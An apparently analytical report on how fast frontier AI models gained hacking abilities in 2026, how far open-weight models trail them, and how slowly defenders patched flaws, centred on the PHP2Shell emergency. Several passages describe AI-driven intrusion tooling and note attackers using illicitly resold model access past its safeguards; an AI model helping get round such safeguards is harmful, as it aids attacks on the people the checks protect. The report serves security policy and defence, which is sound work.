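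Both answers can be right because they concern different losses. A rolling limit only delays someone who needs a fixed ability, but for someone who needs to keep up with competitors who have access, the loss lasts as long as the policy does. A developer can therefore honestly call its limit on each model temporary, but if R stays longer than G, it should not call its practice of restricting the newest model temporary.

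## How fast do attackers gain new abilities?

In 2026 the most capable models made at least two clear jumps in hacking ability, about five months apart. Open-weight models trailed them by roughly four to seven months. But the AI-assisted attacks that British officials described in November exploited familiar weaknesses.

### The jump to Mythos Preview

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for attack exercises. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

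In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the earlier models, completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to complete every step, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Completing every step matters more than the six-step increase in the average, because an attacker usually gains little from an intrusion that stalls halfway.

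AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, as *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported. It was also the first model to solve Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

These networks were easy targets because they had no human defenders or defensive software, and the tests did not penalize a model for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once it had access to their networks. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

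Tests of exploit building support the same conclusion. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit building, into a single index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. On one of those benchmarks, in which a model must crash programs using 1,507 past flaws, Opus 4.6 scored 74 percent and Mythos Preview came close to the maximum.

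### Were Mythos's abilities overstated?

Some critics argued that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on many tests, and that its public release had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI found two reasons the models had looked similar. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, rather than the stronger version that Project Glasswing members received. Both models also scored near the maximum on several older benchmarks, which hid the difference between them. Newer, harder tests showed that Mythos Preview was clearly better at building exploits.

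Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws on public record across 21 large organizations was 142 percent above the 2025 average in April and 262 percent above it in May. But those organizations were also searching much harder, and Anthropic paid for much of the work. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much running them.

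Some direct evidence supports this. The startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos Preview. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked data-transfer tool, had reportedly already run several AI scanners on their code. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it worked better than the earlier tools.

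Recognizing a flaw that someone else has already found may be much easier than discovering it in a large program. But people can divide the search among many copies of a cheap model, so good software for directing it can make up for some of the model's weakness. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's improvement over its predecessors was in raising fewer false alarms and better judging how serious each flaw was. Both save human time, which is often scarcer than computing power.

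So Anthropic's restriction probably denied attackers more help with building exploits than with finding flaws. Better tools don't remove the advantage of a stronger model, because attackers can use those tools with strong models too. AISI's results for Mythos Preview were still improving when the model reached its computing limit.

### Later models

Mythos 5 brought a smaller improvement. It succeeded 36.7 percent of the time on CyScenarioBench, a set of complete attack scenarios from the security company Irregular, compared with 29.2 percent for Mythos Preview, according to figures that Epoch AI collected.

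The next large jump came with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra averaged 59 percent on CyScenarioBench, against 27 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of that gain was OpenAI catching up with Anthropic, but 59 percent is far above Mythos 5's score. Irregular also had both models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14 to 63 percent on the easy challenges and from 17 to 39 percent on the hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, Elite.

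A perfect benchmark score can overstate a model's ability. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in part of a web browser. It scored 39.0 percent on a version rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The model may have learned about the older flaws in training, or the newer ones may be harder. Either way, the 39 percent score better indicates how it would do against up-to-date software.

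The latest result comes from the Zero Energy range, which AISI built because The Last Ones had become too easy. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research, with much stronger protections and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reported that both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs.

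The newer model was also faster and cheaper to run. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

Zero Energy was harder than earlier ranges but easier than a well-run company network. It had automated protection on its machines, but no security staff or AI system to respond to an intrusion. AISI turned off one of Windows' standard protections for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended. The network was small, had no real users and used no cloud services. However, Zorz notes that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the models' results. AISI disabled the models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer could not simply repeat the test.

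| Change of model | Measure | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview (early version) | Average steps completed on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 16 | 22 |
| Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 | Success on CyScenarioBench | 29.2% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | Success on CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy runs solved | None | All completed runs |
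| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | Median time to solve Zero Energy | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |

Only some releases give attackers new abilities. Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, which came 149 days apart, both did things that earlier models could not, so each looks like a new capability generation. Mythos 5 and GPT-6.2 Astra look more like upgrades, although an upgrade that cuts the cost of an attack by more than half could still lead to more attacks.

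One interval is weak evidence for the value of G. AISI has published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, and one of Anthropic's later models might have passed the test before September.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Most attackers cannot get a restricted model from its developer, so the time until an open-weight model can do the same things is a reasonable first estimate of the diffusion lag, L.

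AISI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by matching each open-weight model with a closed model that performs about as well, then counting the months between their release dates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) put the lag at 4 to 7 months. AISI had earlier measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

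The range of 4 to 7 months comes from two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, that each test a specific skill. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and it did about as well on these tasks as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second kind of test is the cyber range. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model seven months older that had never been among the best at hacking. Open-weight models may therefore be closer to the frontier on single tasks than on long attacks, which require following a plan over many steps. AISI gives the range results less weight because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks.

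In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, scored where the best closed models had been 6 to 7 months earlier on Epoch's cyber index, which mostly reflects exploit building. This lag is longer than AISI's result for short tasks but about the same as its result for the range. The two organizations used different tests and models, so their figures don't show that the gap widened between July and October.

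Both also find a longer lag in at least some cyber tests than Epoch AI finds in general ability, where it estimates that open-weight models have trailed by four months on average since January 2026. Using the general figure for cyber could underestimate how long a limit stays useful.

Some accounts put open-weight models closer to the frontier than these measurements do. Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University wrote in CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won’t stop the cyber threats they create* (2026) that early research suggested GLM-5.2 might match the latest American models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber work when it was released, but significantly weaker than the best closed US models. Ji and Lohn's argument for investing in defense depends only on other developers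 catching up eventually.

**A large jump may take longer to spread.** AISI warned that the lag it measured does not predict how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview. By a rough calculation from the two Epoch AI estimates, they would match it 13 to 14 months after its release, in May or June 2027. This assumes that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend and that open-weight models keep following that trend six to seven months behind. Mythos's lead is very uncertain, which widens the range to 9 to 20 months. Z.ai or a rival could make a similar jump and get there sooner. But a developer that restricts an unusually strong model could gain more time than the average lag suggests.

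**Old abilities also become cheaper as they spread.** A full-length run on one of AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. AISI estimated the cost at $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model is weaker on long attacks, but at that price an attacker can afford many failures. Once developers publish a model's weights, they can no longer monitor its users or withdraw it. AISI also found that the safeguards built into these models hardly interfered with its tests.

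Attackers don't always have to wait for an open-weight model. For example, they can buy access to a closed one from illegal resellers, although they would still have to get past its safeguards. For those who succeed, L could be much shorter than any of these estimates.

### The disclosures of October 2026

The most serious test of defenders so far came on October 21, when the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 percent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Together the flaws, known as PHP2Shell, could let an outsider take control of a web server without logging in.

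*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the problem one of the most impactful security issues in recent memory and said advanced AI had found it before attackers did. Researchers at the security company Wiz, who helped disclose the flaws, said the newest models had made it substantially easier to turn a decade-old bug into a working exploit, according to *PHP Patches Fix Critical PHP2Shell RCE Vulnerabilities* (Cross, 2026). The bug had done little harm for years, and it became an emergency partly because models had become better at building exploits.

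Finding the flaws first did not prevent attacks. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers first tried to exploit them on October 17, four days before the fixes came out, and that mass activity began shortly after the fixes. This fits OpenAI's account if researchers found the flaws before October 17 and attackers either learned of the work or found the same flaws independently.

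Many websites went offline that week, mostly because their operators shut them down as a precaution. Popular AI (2026) cautioned in *PHP2Shell* that the downtime did not show that anyone had hacked those sites. However, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that hackers linked to China had used the flaws against targets in four countries, compromising 24 firewalls and breaching a network with ties to the US government.

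PHP2Shell was one of several critical flaws disclosed that month, which some people called "Black October". Another was in GitLab, a service where programmers store and build software. The number of disclosures doesn't measure harm by itself, since defenders who search harder will report more flaws. But attackers can also learn from each report where to look on machines whose owners haven't installed the fix.

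### What British officials saw

For much of the year, officials saw many more software flaws but no similar growth in attacks. On September 22, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had issued fixes at record rates since June without a comparable rise in cyberattacks. Experts had still not seen a matching rise in exploitation by November 3, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned that such a rise was likely.

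Three weeks later, NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reported that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. The two November statements may both be right, because victims and investigators need time to recognize and report an attack, and AI-assisted attacks can increase a lot while still rising more slowly than the number of newly found flaws.

Attackers were using programs that let an AI model plan and carry out an intrusion with little supervision. Security professionals had designed these programs for authorized testing. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers combined them with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones. One such program, Artex, was reportedly used to breach the European Commission, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-backed groups were using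 it.

The NCSC found that these attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than a human attacker's, but they exploited no new weaknesses. The tools gave a typical attacker no capability they couldn't have gained another way. The attacks were also noisy, which made them easy to detect. Ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

The NCSC's account is the best evidence for the view that weaker models with better tools are already enough to cause harm, but it may understate what the strongest attackers can do. The NCSC can only describe attacks that someone noticed, and people are most likely to notice noisy attacks on familiar weaknesses. A spy agency that used a new model to find an unknown flaw would try to avoid detection.

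NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) came out on December 1, a week after the agency described attacks that were not novel. The two are consistent, because the November findings cover what attackers had been doing with the models they had, while the December warning is about what the newest models make possible.

### Lambert's reassessment

Events in October also tested a prediction about open-weight models. A few weeks earlier, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model in April. He expected more security incidents, but thought risk would have risen faster rather than jumped suddenly. As evidence, he pointed to GLM-5.3, which he thought had reached Mythos's level, and said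 little had visibly changed more than a month after its release.

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on October 30, Lambert (2026) wrote that he largely stood by this but was nervous about it. He conceded that "fine" was a poor word for an expensive and forced change in how people build and maintain software. He also gave more credit to AI safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability rather than a collapse. He still objected to stronger claims, such as podcast host Rob Wiblin's warning in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. He wrote that the disorder had so far been confined to companies running large digital products, though that could change.

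Lambert points out that finding an exploit is only one stage of doing harm. His example is an experiment in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Epoch AI started from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. An attacker with such an exploit would still have to reach victims and make use of whatever the attack obtained.

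The lack of visible damage in the first few weeks after GLM-5.3's release is weaker evidence than Lambert first thought. A few weeks is a short time, especially when investigators can take that long to report an attack. GLM-5.3 may also have been weaker than Mythos Preview. It came out by about mid-September, and the lag that Epoch AI measured would put its abilities at the level of the best closed models in March or earlier, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If so, no one has yet seen what happens when everyone can download a model as strong as Mythos Preview.

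The October PHP emergency does not prove the opposite view either. It began with flaws that researchers had studied using advanced AI, so it provides little evidence of what would have happened if developers had kept open-weight models off the internet.

### Does harm follow new models or old abilities?

The timing fits both explanations. The NCSC dates the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. By then attackers could download GLM-5.3, but OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra that month.

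The attackers used cheap models and known weaknesses, which suggests that most of the harm so far has come from older abilities becoming cheap and easy to use. PHP2Shell is an important exception. The newest models helped researchers turn an old bug into a serious threat, and attackers were exploiting it before most defenders could respond. A new model can therefore affect security long before criminals have a copy of it, because the flaws that defenders find with it eventually become public.

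If most harm comes from abilities that have already spread, defenders have some time between a model's first appearance and its worst effects. But this delay does not by itself make periods of attacker advantage less frequent. If each new generation of abilities reaches attackers six months late, these periods start six months later but occur just as often.

If jumps in capability arrive at random, five months apart on average, and each brings limits that last until open-weight models catch up, the share of time without limits depends on how long catching up takes. With a 4-month lag, no limits would be in force about 45 percent of the time. With a 7-month lag, that falls to about 25 percent. If the jumps were evenly spaced, a 7-month lag would keep limits in force all the time, because each new jump would arrive before the previous limits ended.

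The NCSC's findings also suggest that limiting the newest model gives more protection to organizations that have fixed their familiar weaknesses and mainly have to fear attackers who can find new ones. A hospital with an exposed password or an old unpatched server is already vulnerable to attackers using models that anyone can download, and restricting the newest model won't remove that risk.

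## How long do defenses take to mature?

Defenses can mature within a few months when one company writes, runs and updates the software. They take years for abandoned websites and old industrial equipment, some of which will never be fixed. AI has greatly sped up the search for flaws, but people still do most of the work between finding a flaw and installing its patch.

### From a suspected flaw to a tested patch

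By May 22, 2026, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious (high or critical severity). Companies that searched their own code also found many bugs. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 in its most important systems, 400 of them serious.

Somebody then has to check that each flaw is real. Anthropic and six outside security firms reproduced the flaws, rated their severity again, looked for existing fixes and wrote reports for the maintainers. The numbers fell sharply along the way:

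| Stage, as of May 22, 2026 | Flaws in open-source projects |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated the flaw serious | 6,202 |
| People assessed it | 1,752 |
| They confirmed it was real | 1,587 |
| They confirmed it was real and serious | 1,094 |
| Maintainers received a report of a serious flaw | 530 |
| Maintainers patched it | 75 |

The 530 reported flaws include 175 that nobody had checked, because some maintainers asked for reports right away. False alarms explain little of the drop, since nine in ten of the assessed flaws were real. There were too few people to assess the flaws, and Anthropic had yet to report another 827 that had been confirmed.

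Maintainers also receive reports from other people using AI models, and many of those reports are worthless. The security team for the programming language PHP has published 15 flaws since July 1. Over the same period, it worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). AI helps the team validate reports and group those with the same cause. But the team is a small group of volunteers and paid contractors, and one of them has to read every report and try to reproduce it before the team reaches a verdict, according to Daubois's *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (2026).

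Next, maintainers have to write the patch. Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. That figure is probably too optimistic, because maintainers had not yet patched most of the flaws, and the average leaves out the difficult ones that remain. Edgescan, a security testing company, puts the average time to fix a flaw in the software sector at about 63 days.

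The backlog of unfixed flaws matters more than the time it takes to fix any one of them. Anthropic knew of 629 fixes by November 2, or roughly 90 a month since April. At that pace, fixing the other flaws it had reported would take about four more years. The wait could be shorter because Anthropic doesn't learn of every fix, but it also keeps reporting new flaws, which add to the backlog.

AI models can draft patches, and companies have used them to repair their own code quickly. Testing is harder to hand over to AI, because a change that removes a flaw may also break other programs that relied on the old behavior. The patch can also add a flaw of its own. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites experts who warn that AI-generated code introduces new flaws in more than 10 percent of cases.

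The last step is installation, and AI has so far added to that work. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, put more than five times as many patches as usual into one release, and Microsoft expects its monthly batches to keep growing. Every customer has to install these patches, and careful customers test them first. Patching software inside devices takes more steps. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library in billions of devices, that would let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. The library's developers have patched the flaw, but a device stays vulnerable until its manufacturer builds the new version into an update and the owner installs it.

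### Why a patch can start an attack

An attacker can find a flaw by comparing the program before and after the patch and seeing which lines changed. Releasing a patch therefore puts users who have not installed it in more danger, because a flaw that few people knew about becomes easy to locate.

Defenders have always had to race attackers, and AI has made the attackers faster. Volker Dusch, a security engineer at the PHP Foundation, said that people can now turn a patch into an exploit much faster than before, even without the program's source code (Barnes, 2026, *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*). With a good model, the work can take only hours. An open-weight model produced Epoch AI's Firefox exploits in this way.

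The software industry's disclosure rules come from a slower period. By convention, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the maintainers privately and publishes the details 90 days after discovery. If a patch is ready sooner, the researcher publishes about 45 days after the patch, so users have time to install it. Anthropic follows these rules.

The 90 days protect users only if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime, which becomes less likely as more people search the same code with similar models. In open-source software, the patch is public from the first day, so holding back the written explanation for 45 days does little against an attacker whose model can work out the flaw from the changed code. Shorter deadlines alone would not solve this, since maintainers are already asking for more time. Maintainers need to get patches to users almost as soon as the patches become public, which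 PHP's developers attempted in October.

### The PHP patch of October 2026

In 2024, two years before the PHP2Shell emergency, a PHP developer saw the first signs of the flaw behind it while fixing something else. PHP limits how much memory each web request can use. If a request hit that limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave unfinished data behind and later treat it as valid, which gave an attacker a way to run code on the server. Nobody knew how to exploit the flaw at the time, and every proposed repair had a serious drawback, such as breaking older programs or forcing changes on many outside developers. The security team made decisions by consensus, couldn't agree on which drawback to accept, and stopped and restarted the work over many months. The PHP Foundation called this a structural failure and said the team is moving toward majority decisions.

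AI-assisted research ended the delay. The security firm Calif began an audit of PHP on July 30, 2026, through an OpenAI program that gives open-source projects access to its restricted cyber models. Twelve days later, Calif reported a way to take over a server, and OpenAI reported the same underlying flaw the same day. This is some evidence that two teams can now find the same flaw quickly, although both were examining PHP as part of one program. Wiz and OpenAI later reported further ways to attack PHP.

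The fix came out 71 days after the first reports, on October 21. PHP's developers worked on it full time, eventually through nights and weekends. According to Dusch, the same mistake could occur in many places in the code, and missing one would have meant another emergency release.

Much of the remaining work was getting the fix to users. The PHP project publishes source code, but most users get PHP from others, such as the makers of the Linux systems Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat, who each had to prepare their own version. The team gave these distributors the fix in advance under an embargo, an agreement to keep it secret until a set time. OpenAI and Wiz contacted large cloud hosts, and firewall companies such as Cloudflare prepared rules to block attacks on sites that had not updated. Barnes (2026) reports in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that close to 100 companies took part. Krazit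 (2026) points out in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that they needed secrecy because current models can produce exploits quickly once people know of a flaw.

News of the flaws leaked about two days before the planned release. On October 20 their identification numbers began to circulate online, and Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit working, which spread even after the company deleted it. The PHP team moved the release forward by a day, to 14:00 UTC on October 21. It could not release the fix immediately because distributors were still packaging it. At 07:41 that morning, the distributor Chainguard published its corrected version, more than six hours before everyone else. Attackers could now study the fix while most users could not yet install it.

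Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said an early release was justified because several security vendors had confirmed real attacks. He also said his company had found the flaw itself on the night of October 16, using a leading AI model and a simple prompt, after a researcher mentioned only that something was coming in PHP. If he is right, a skilled team needed only a vague rumor to find one of the year's most serious flaws within hours. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that the vendors had seen only failed attempts and that Chainguard had not consulted the PHP team. Barnes sided with Adermann, arguing that someone is always probing, so an embargo that ends at the first sign of probing could never last.

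According to CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026), the company's temporary defense, a firewall rule that blocks requests resembling the attack, went live 3 hours and 47 minutes before PHP released its patch. Within five days, 1,187 internet addresses had sent such requests to machines CrowdSec monitors, but the company saw no mass exploitation and knew of no public exploit that worked reliably against a standard installation. So although models can often turn a patch into an exploit within hours, a flaw that is hard to exploit may still delay most attackers for days. The later breaches by hackers linked to China showed that this flaw did not delay all of them.

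Installing the fix was slower and much less even. Many operators spent the first day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the corrected version and how to tell whether it had installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Nine days after the release, Whittaker judged in *PHP had a rough week for security* (2026) that the coordinated release had probably prevented many break-ins. He thought it was also lucky that the flaws were hard to exploit. But much of the internet was still vulnerable, and he expected patching to continue for some time.

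Researchers at Cisco estimated that about half of all vulnerable PHP systems may never receive a patch. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reported that the scanning service VirusTotal found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them, or 15 percent, ran versions that PHP's developers no longer support. Only 85,000 were known to have been running the latest version available before the emergency, though many servers don't reveal their version.

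Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* lists no official fix for PHP 8.1 or older. Some distributors prepared their own fixes for old versions with the PHP team's help, so some unsupported versions can still be patched. Devices are harder to fix when their owners don't know they contain PHP. The security analyst Adrian Sanabria gave the examples of a 12-year-old home router and the storage boxes in many offices. He considered these low risk as long as outsiders can't reach them over the internet, and advised people to patch public websites first.

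The PHP fix arrived more than six months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, even though PHP had paid developers, help from two leading AI companies and the attention of the whole industry. Most open-source projects have far less help.

### What AI does not speed up

**Volunteers have limited time.** If a model finds ten times as many flaws, a volunteer with a job and a family still can't review ten times as many patches. PHP's team could set aside all other work in August because the PHP Foundation paid several of its members full time. Even there, Whittaker noted, the number of reports has grown while the number of contributors has stayed about the same.

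**Industrial equipment is hard to change.** Water and electric utilities often depend on old computers and control systems, and CSIS expects that protecting them will be expensive and require some custom work for each site. An AI model may find a flaw in an afternoon, but engineers still have to write a fix for an unusual machine and find a safe time to install it.

**Hurried patches can cause outages.** The best-known case is the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024. In November 2026, the US National Security Agency's systems suffered an outage that the US director of national intelligence attributed to the rush to patch flaws found by AI (Associated Press, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*). If an agency with that much expertise can break its own systems this way, a hospital has good reason to test a patch before installing it, even though each day of testing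 leaves it exposed. An operator who skips testing to beat attackers may cause the kind of disruption the patch was meant to prevent, but AI could help by running more tests in less time.

### Proposals to shorten the wait

CSIS wants every organization that uses business software to strengthen its defenses within months, then use AI to watch continuously for new flaws and attacks and repair systems quickly. It acknowledges that the best results for such tools still come from pilots and controlled settings. Its more concrete proposals are meant to reduce specific delays.

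CSIS supports a national clearinghouse to confirm flaws faster and reduce duplicate work. A White House order of June 2026 placed the clearinghouse under the Treasury Department. It would decide which flaws are most urgent and share patches that many organizations can use. This would help with a queue like Anthropic's, where the order of repairs matters because maintainers can't get to everything soon.

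Money would help most with writing patches. CSIS asks Congress to fund open-source projects, small businesses and utilities, and suggests that a nonprofit pool technical expertise for open-source maintainers while leaving them independent. PHP's experience supports this proposal, since paid staff made the 71-day repair possible. But the earlier delay came partly from how the team made decisions, which suggests that money alone is not enough.

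The government could also use its purchasing power. Under the CSIS plan, officials and leading technology companies would agree on minimum security requirements for software, which six months later would apply to everything federal agencies and their contractors buy. Suppliers would then have a strong reason to improve products they also sell to other customers. But six months is longer than the five months between Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, so the rules would always lag somewhat unless they covered general practices, such as how quickly suppliers must issue patches, rather than defenses against particular attacks.

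Small organizations may benefit most from no longer installing patches themselves. CSIS notes that many are moving to cloud services, where a large provider can update thousands of customers at once. The PHP team used the same principle when it gave the biggest hosts the fix first. But moving to the cloud doesn't protect an organization's own laptops and connections, and it makes a mistake by the provider more damaging.

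Other defenses work before any patch exists. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, a second proof of identity at login, and detailed records that help defenders notice an intrusion. Firewall rules like CrowdSec's can come out within hours of a flaw's discovery. These rules leave the flaw in place, and an attacker may find a request that gets past them, but they can keep a site safe enough to run while its owner tests the patch. Disconnecting old industrial equipment from the internet may protect it more than any patch would.

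### Estimates by type of system

D is at least as long as one patch takes, because each new capability exposes many flaws at once. The ranges below are rough estimates of the time from a capability's first appearance until most systems of a given type have patched the serious flaws it exposes or have some other effective protection.

| Type of system | Estimated D | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
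| Services and products that one company writes, runs and updates | 1 to 4 months | Confirming flaws and testing fixes |
| Major web hosts and well-staffed company networks | 4 to 9 months | Waiting for suppliers' patches, then testing them |
| Open-source software with paid developers, such as PHP | 6 to 12 months | Difficult repairs and distribution through many companies |
| Open-source software that volunteers maintain | 1 to 4 years | Too few people for the number of reports |
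| Unsupported websites, old routers and office devices | Years, often until replacement | No patch, or an owner who doesn't know one is needed |
| Power, water and other industrial systems | 3 years or more | Custom repairs and few chances to install them |

If capability generations arrive about five months apart, the company in the first row can usually finish before the next one arrives. For most of the others, D is longer than five months, so their offense windows overlap, as the treadmill argument assumes.

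Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only about four to seven months on cyber tasks, or perhaps 13 to 14 months after a jump as large as Mythos Preview. Limiting access to a closed model can therefore keep a new capability from attackers for most of the time that large hosts and well-staffed companies need to make repairs. But attackers will probably have the capability years before a volunteer project or a water plant finishes its repairs, however long the developer restricts its own model.

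## Will AI run out of software flaws to find?

Every program contains a limited number of flaws, and each fix removes one for good. If defenders remove old flaws faster than developers add new ones, later models will find fewer and fewer flaws, and new generations of AI will stop giving attackers a temporary advantage. This is the strongest reason to expect the treadmill to stop. A few very well-tested programs show early signs of running out of flaws, but even in those programs, people found far more flaws in 2026 than in earlier years.

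### What happened with fuzzers

Anthropic is optimistic partly because of the history of fuzzers, tools that feed a program millions of random inputs and watch for crashes. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, recall that when fuzzers were first used at scale, people feared they would help attackers find flaws faster. They did, but they also became a standard tool for defenders, and the OSS-Fuzz project now uses them to test important open-source software. Carlini and colleagues expect the same of language models. They think the transition may be "tumultuous" but that defenders will eventually gain more than attackers, mainly because developers will be able to fix flaws before releasing new code.

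Software developers outside Anthropic confirm that fuzzing helps defenders. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) calls it fruitful but uneven, because some code is hard to fuzz. But fuzzing has not found every flaw. Mozilla's fuzzing team was still finding new ones in Firefox in August 2026. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times.

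The history of fuzzers is therefore good evidence that defenders can adopt a tool that alarmed them at first, but weak evidence that flaws run out. It also covers only one kind of tool, while the treadmill problem involves a series of increasingly powerful ones. Carlini and colleagues see no reason to think that models' hacking abilities will level off at Mythos Preview, so defenders may face several difficult transitions.

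### Are flaws sparse or dense?

In 2014, Schneier asked whether software flaws are sparse or dense, and Dan Geer, another security expert, took up the question in a speech that year. If a program has 50 serious flaws, fixing 40 of them leaves attackers with few options. If it has 50,000, fixing 40 makes almost no difference, because attackers will find others.

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005), Rescorla reasoned that if fixing flaws uses them up, people should report fewer in a given version of a program as it ages. He looked at four operating systems and found no convincing decline in reports for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1 or FreeBSD 4.0. Reports did decline for Red Hat 6.2, but possibly for reasons other than a shrinking supply of flaws. He concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, in which case years of finding and patching flaws had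 done little to make software safer.

The weakness of this method is that the number of reports also depends on how hard people search. If twice as many people look for flaws, the rate of reports can stay level even as each flaw becomes harder to find.

A 2006 study of OpenBSD was more encouraging. The researchers chose that system because its developers had long made security a priority. They traced the flaws reported over seven and a half years back to the versions that introduced them, to separate flaws in old code from flaws in new code. About 62 percent of the flaws were already there when the period began. Reports of these old flaws became less frequent, so the old code probably became safer, but slowly. The median old flaw survived for at least 2.6 years. This study couldn't measure how hard people were looking for flaws either, so a loss of interest in old code could explain some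 of the decline.

*Software Security Economics* (2012) found no sign of falling fix rates in three other systems, although the time between fixes tended to grow slightly. Together, the older studies suggest that people can use up the flaws in unchanged code, but that human researchers did so too slowly for the effect to show clearly in most programs.

Another way to estimate the number of flaws is to see how often two people find the same one. Suppose two people search a program independently and each finds 100 flaws. If they have 50 in common, the program has about 200 flaws that such a search can find (100 × 100 ÷ 50). If they have only two in common, it has about 5,000. Ecologists use a similar method to count fish in a lake. The estimate is too low when both people use similar methods, because they tend to find the same easy flaws.

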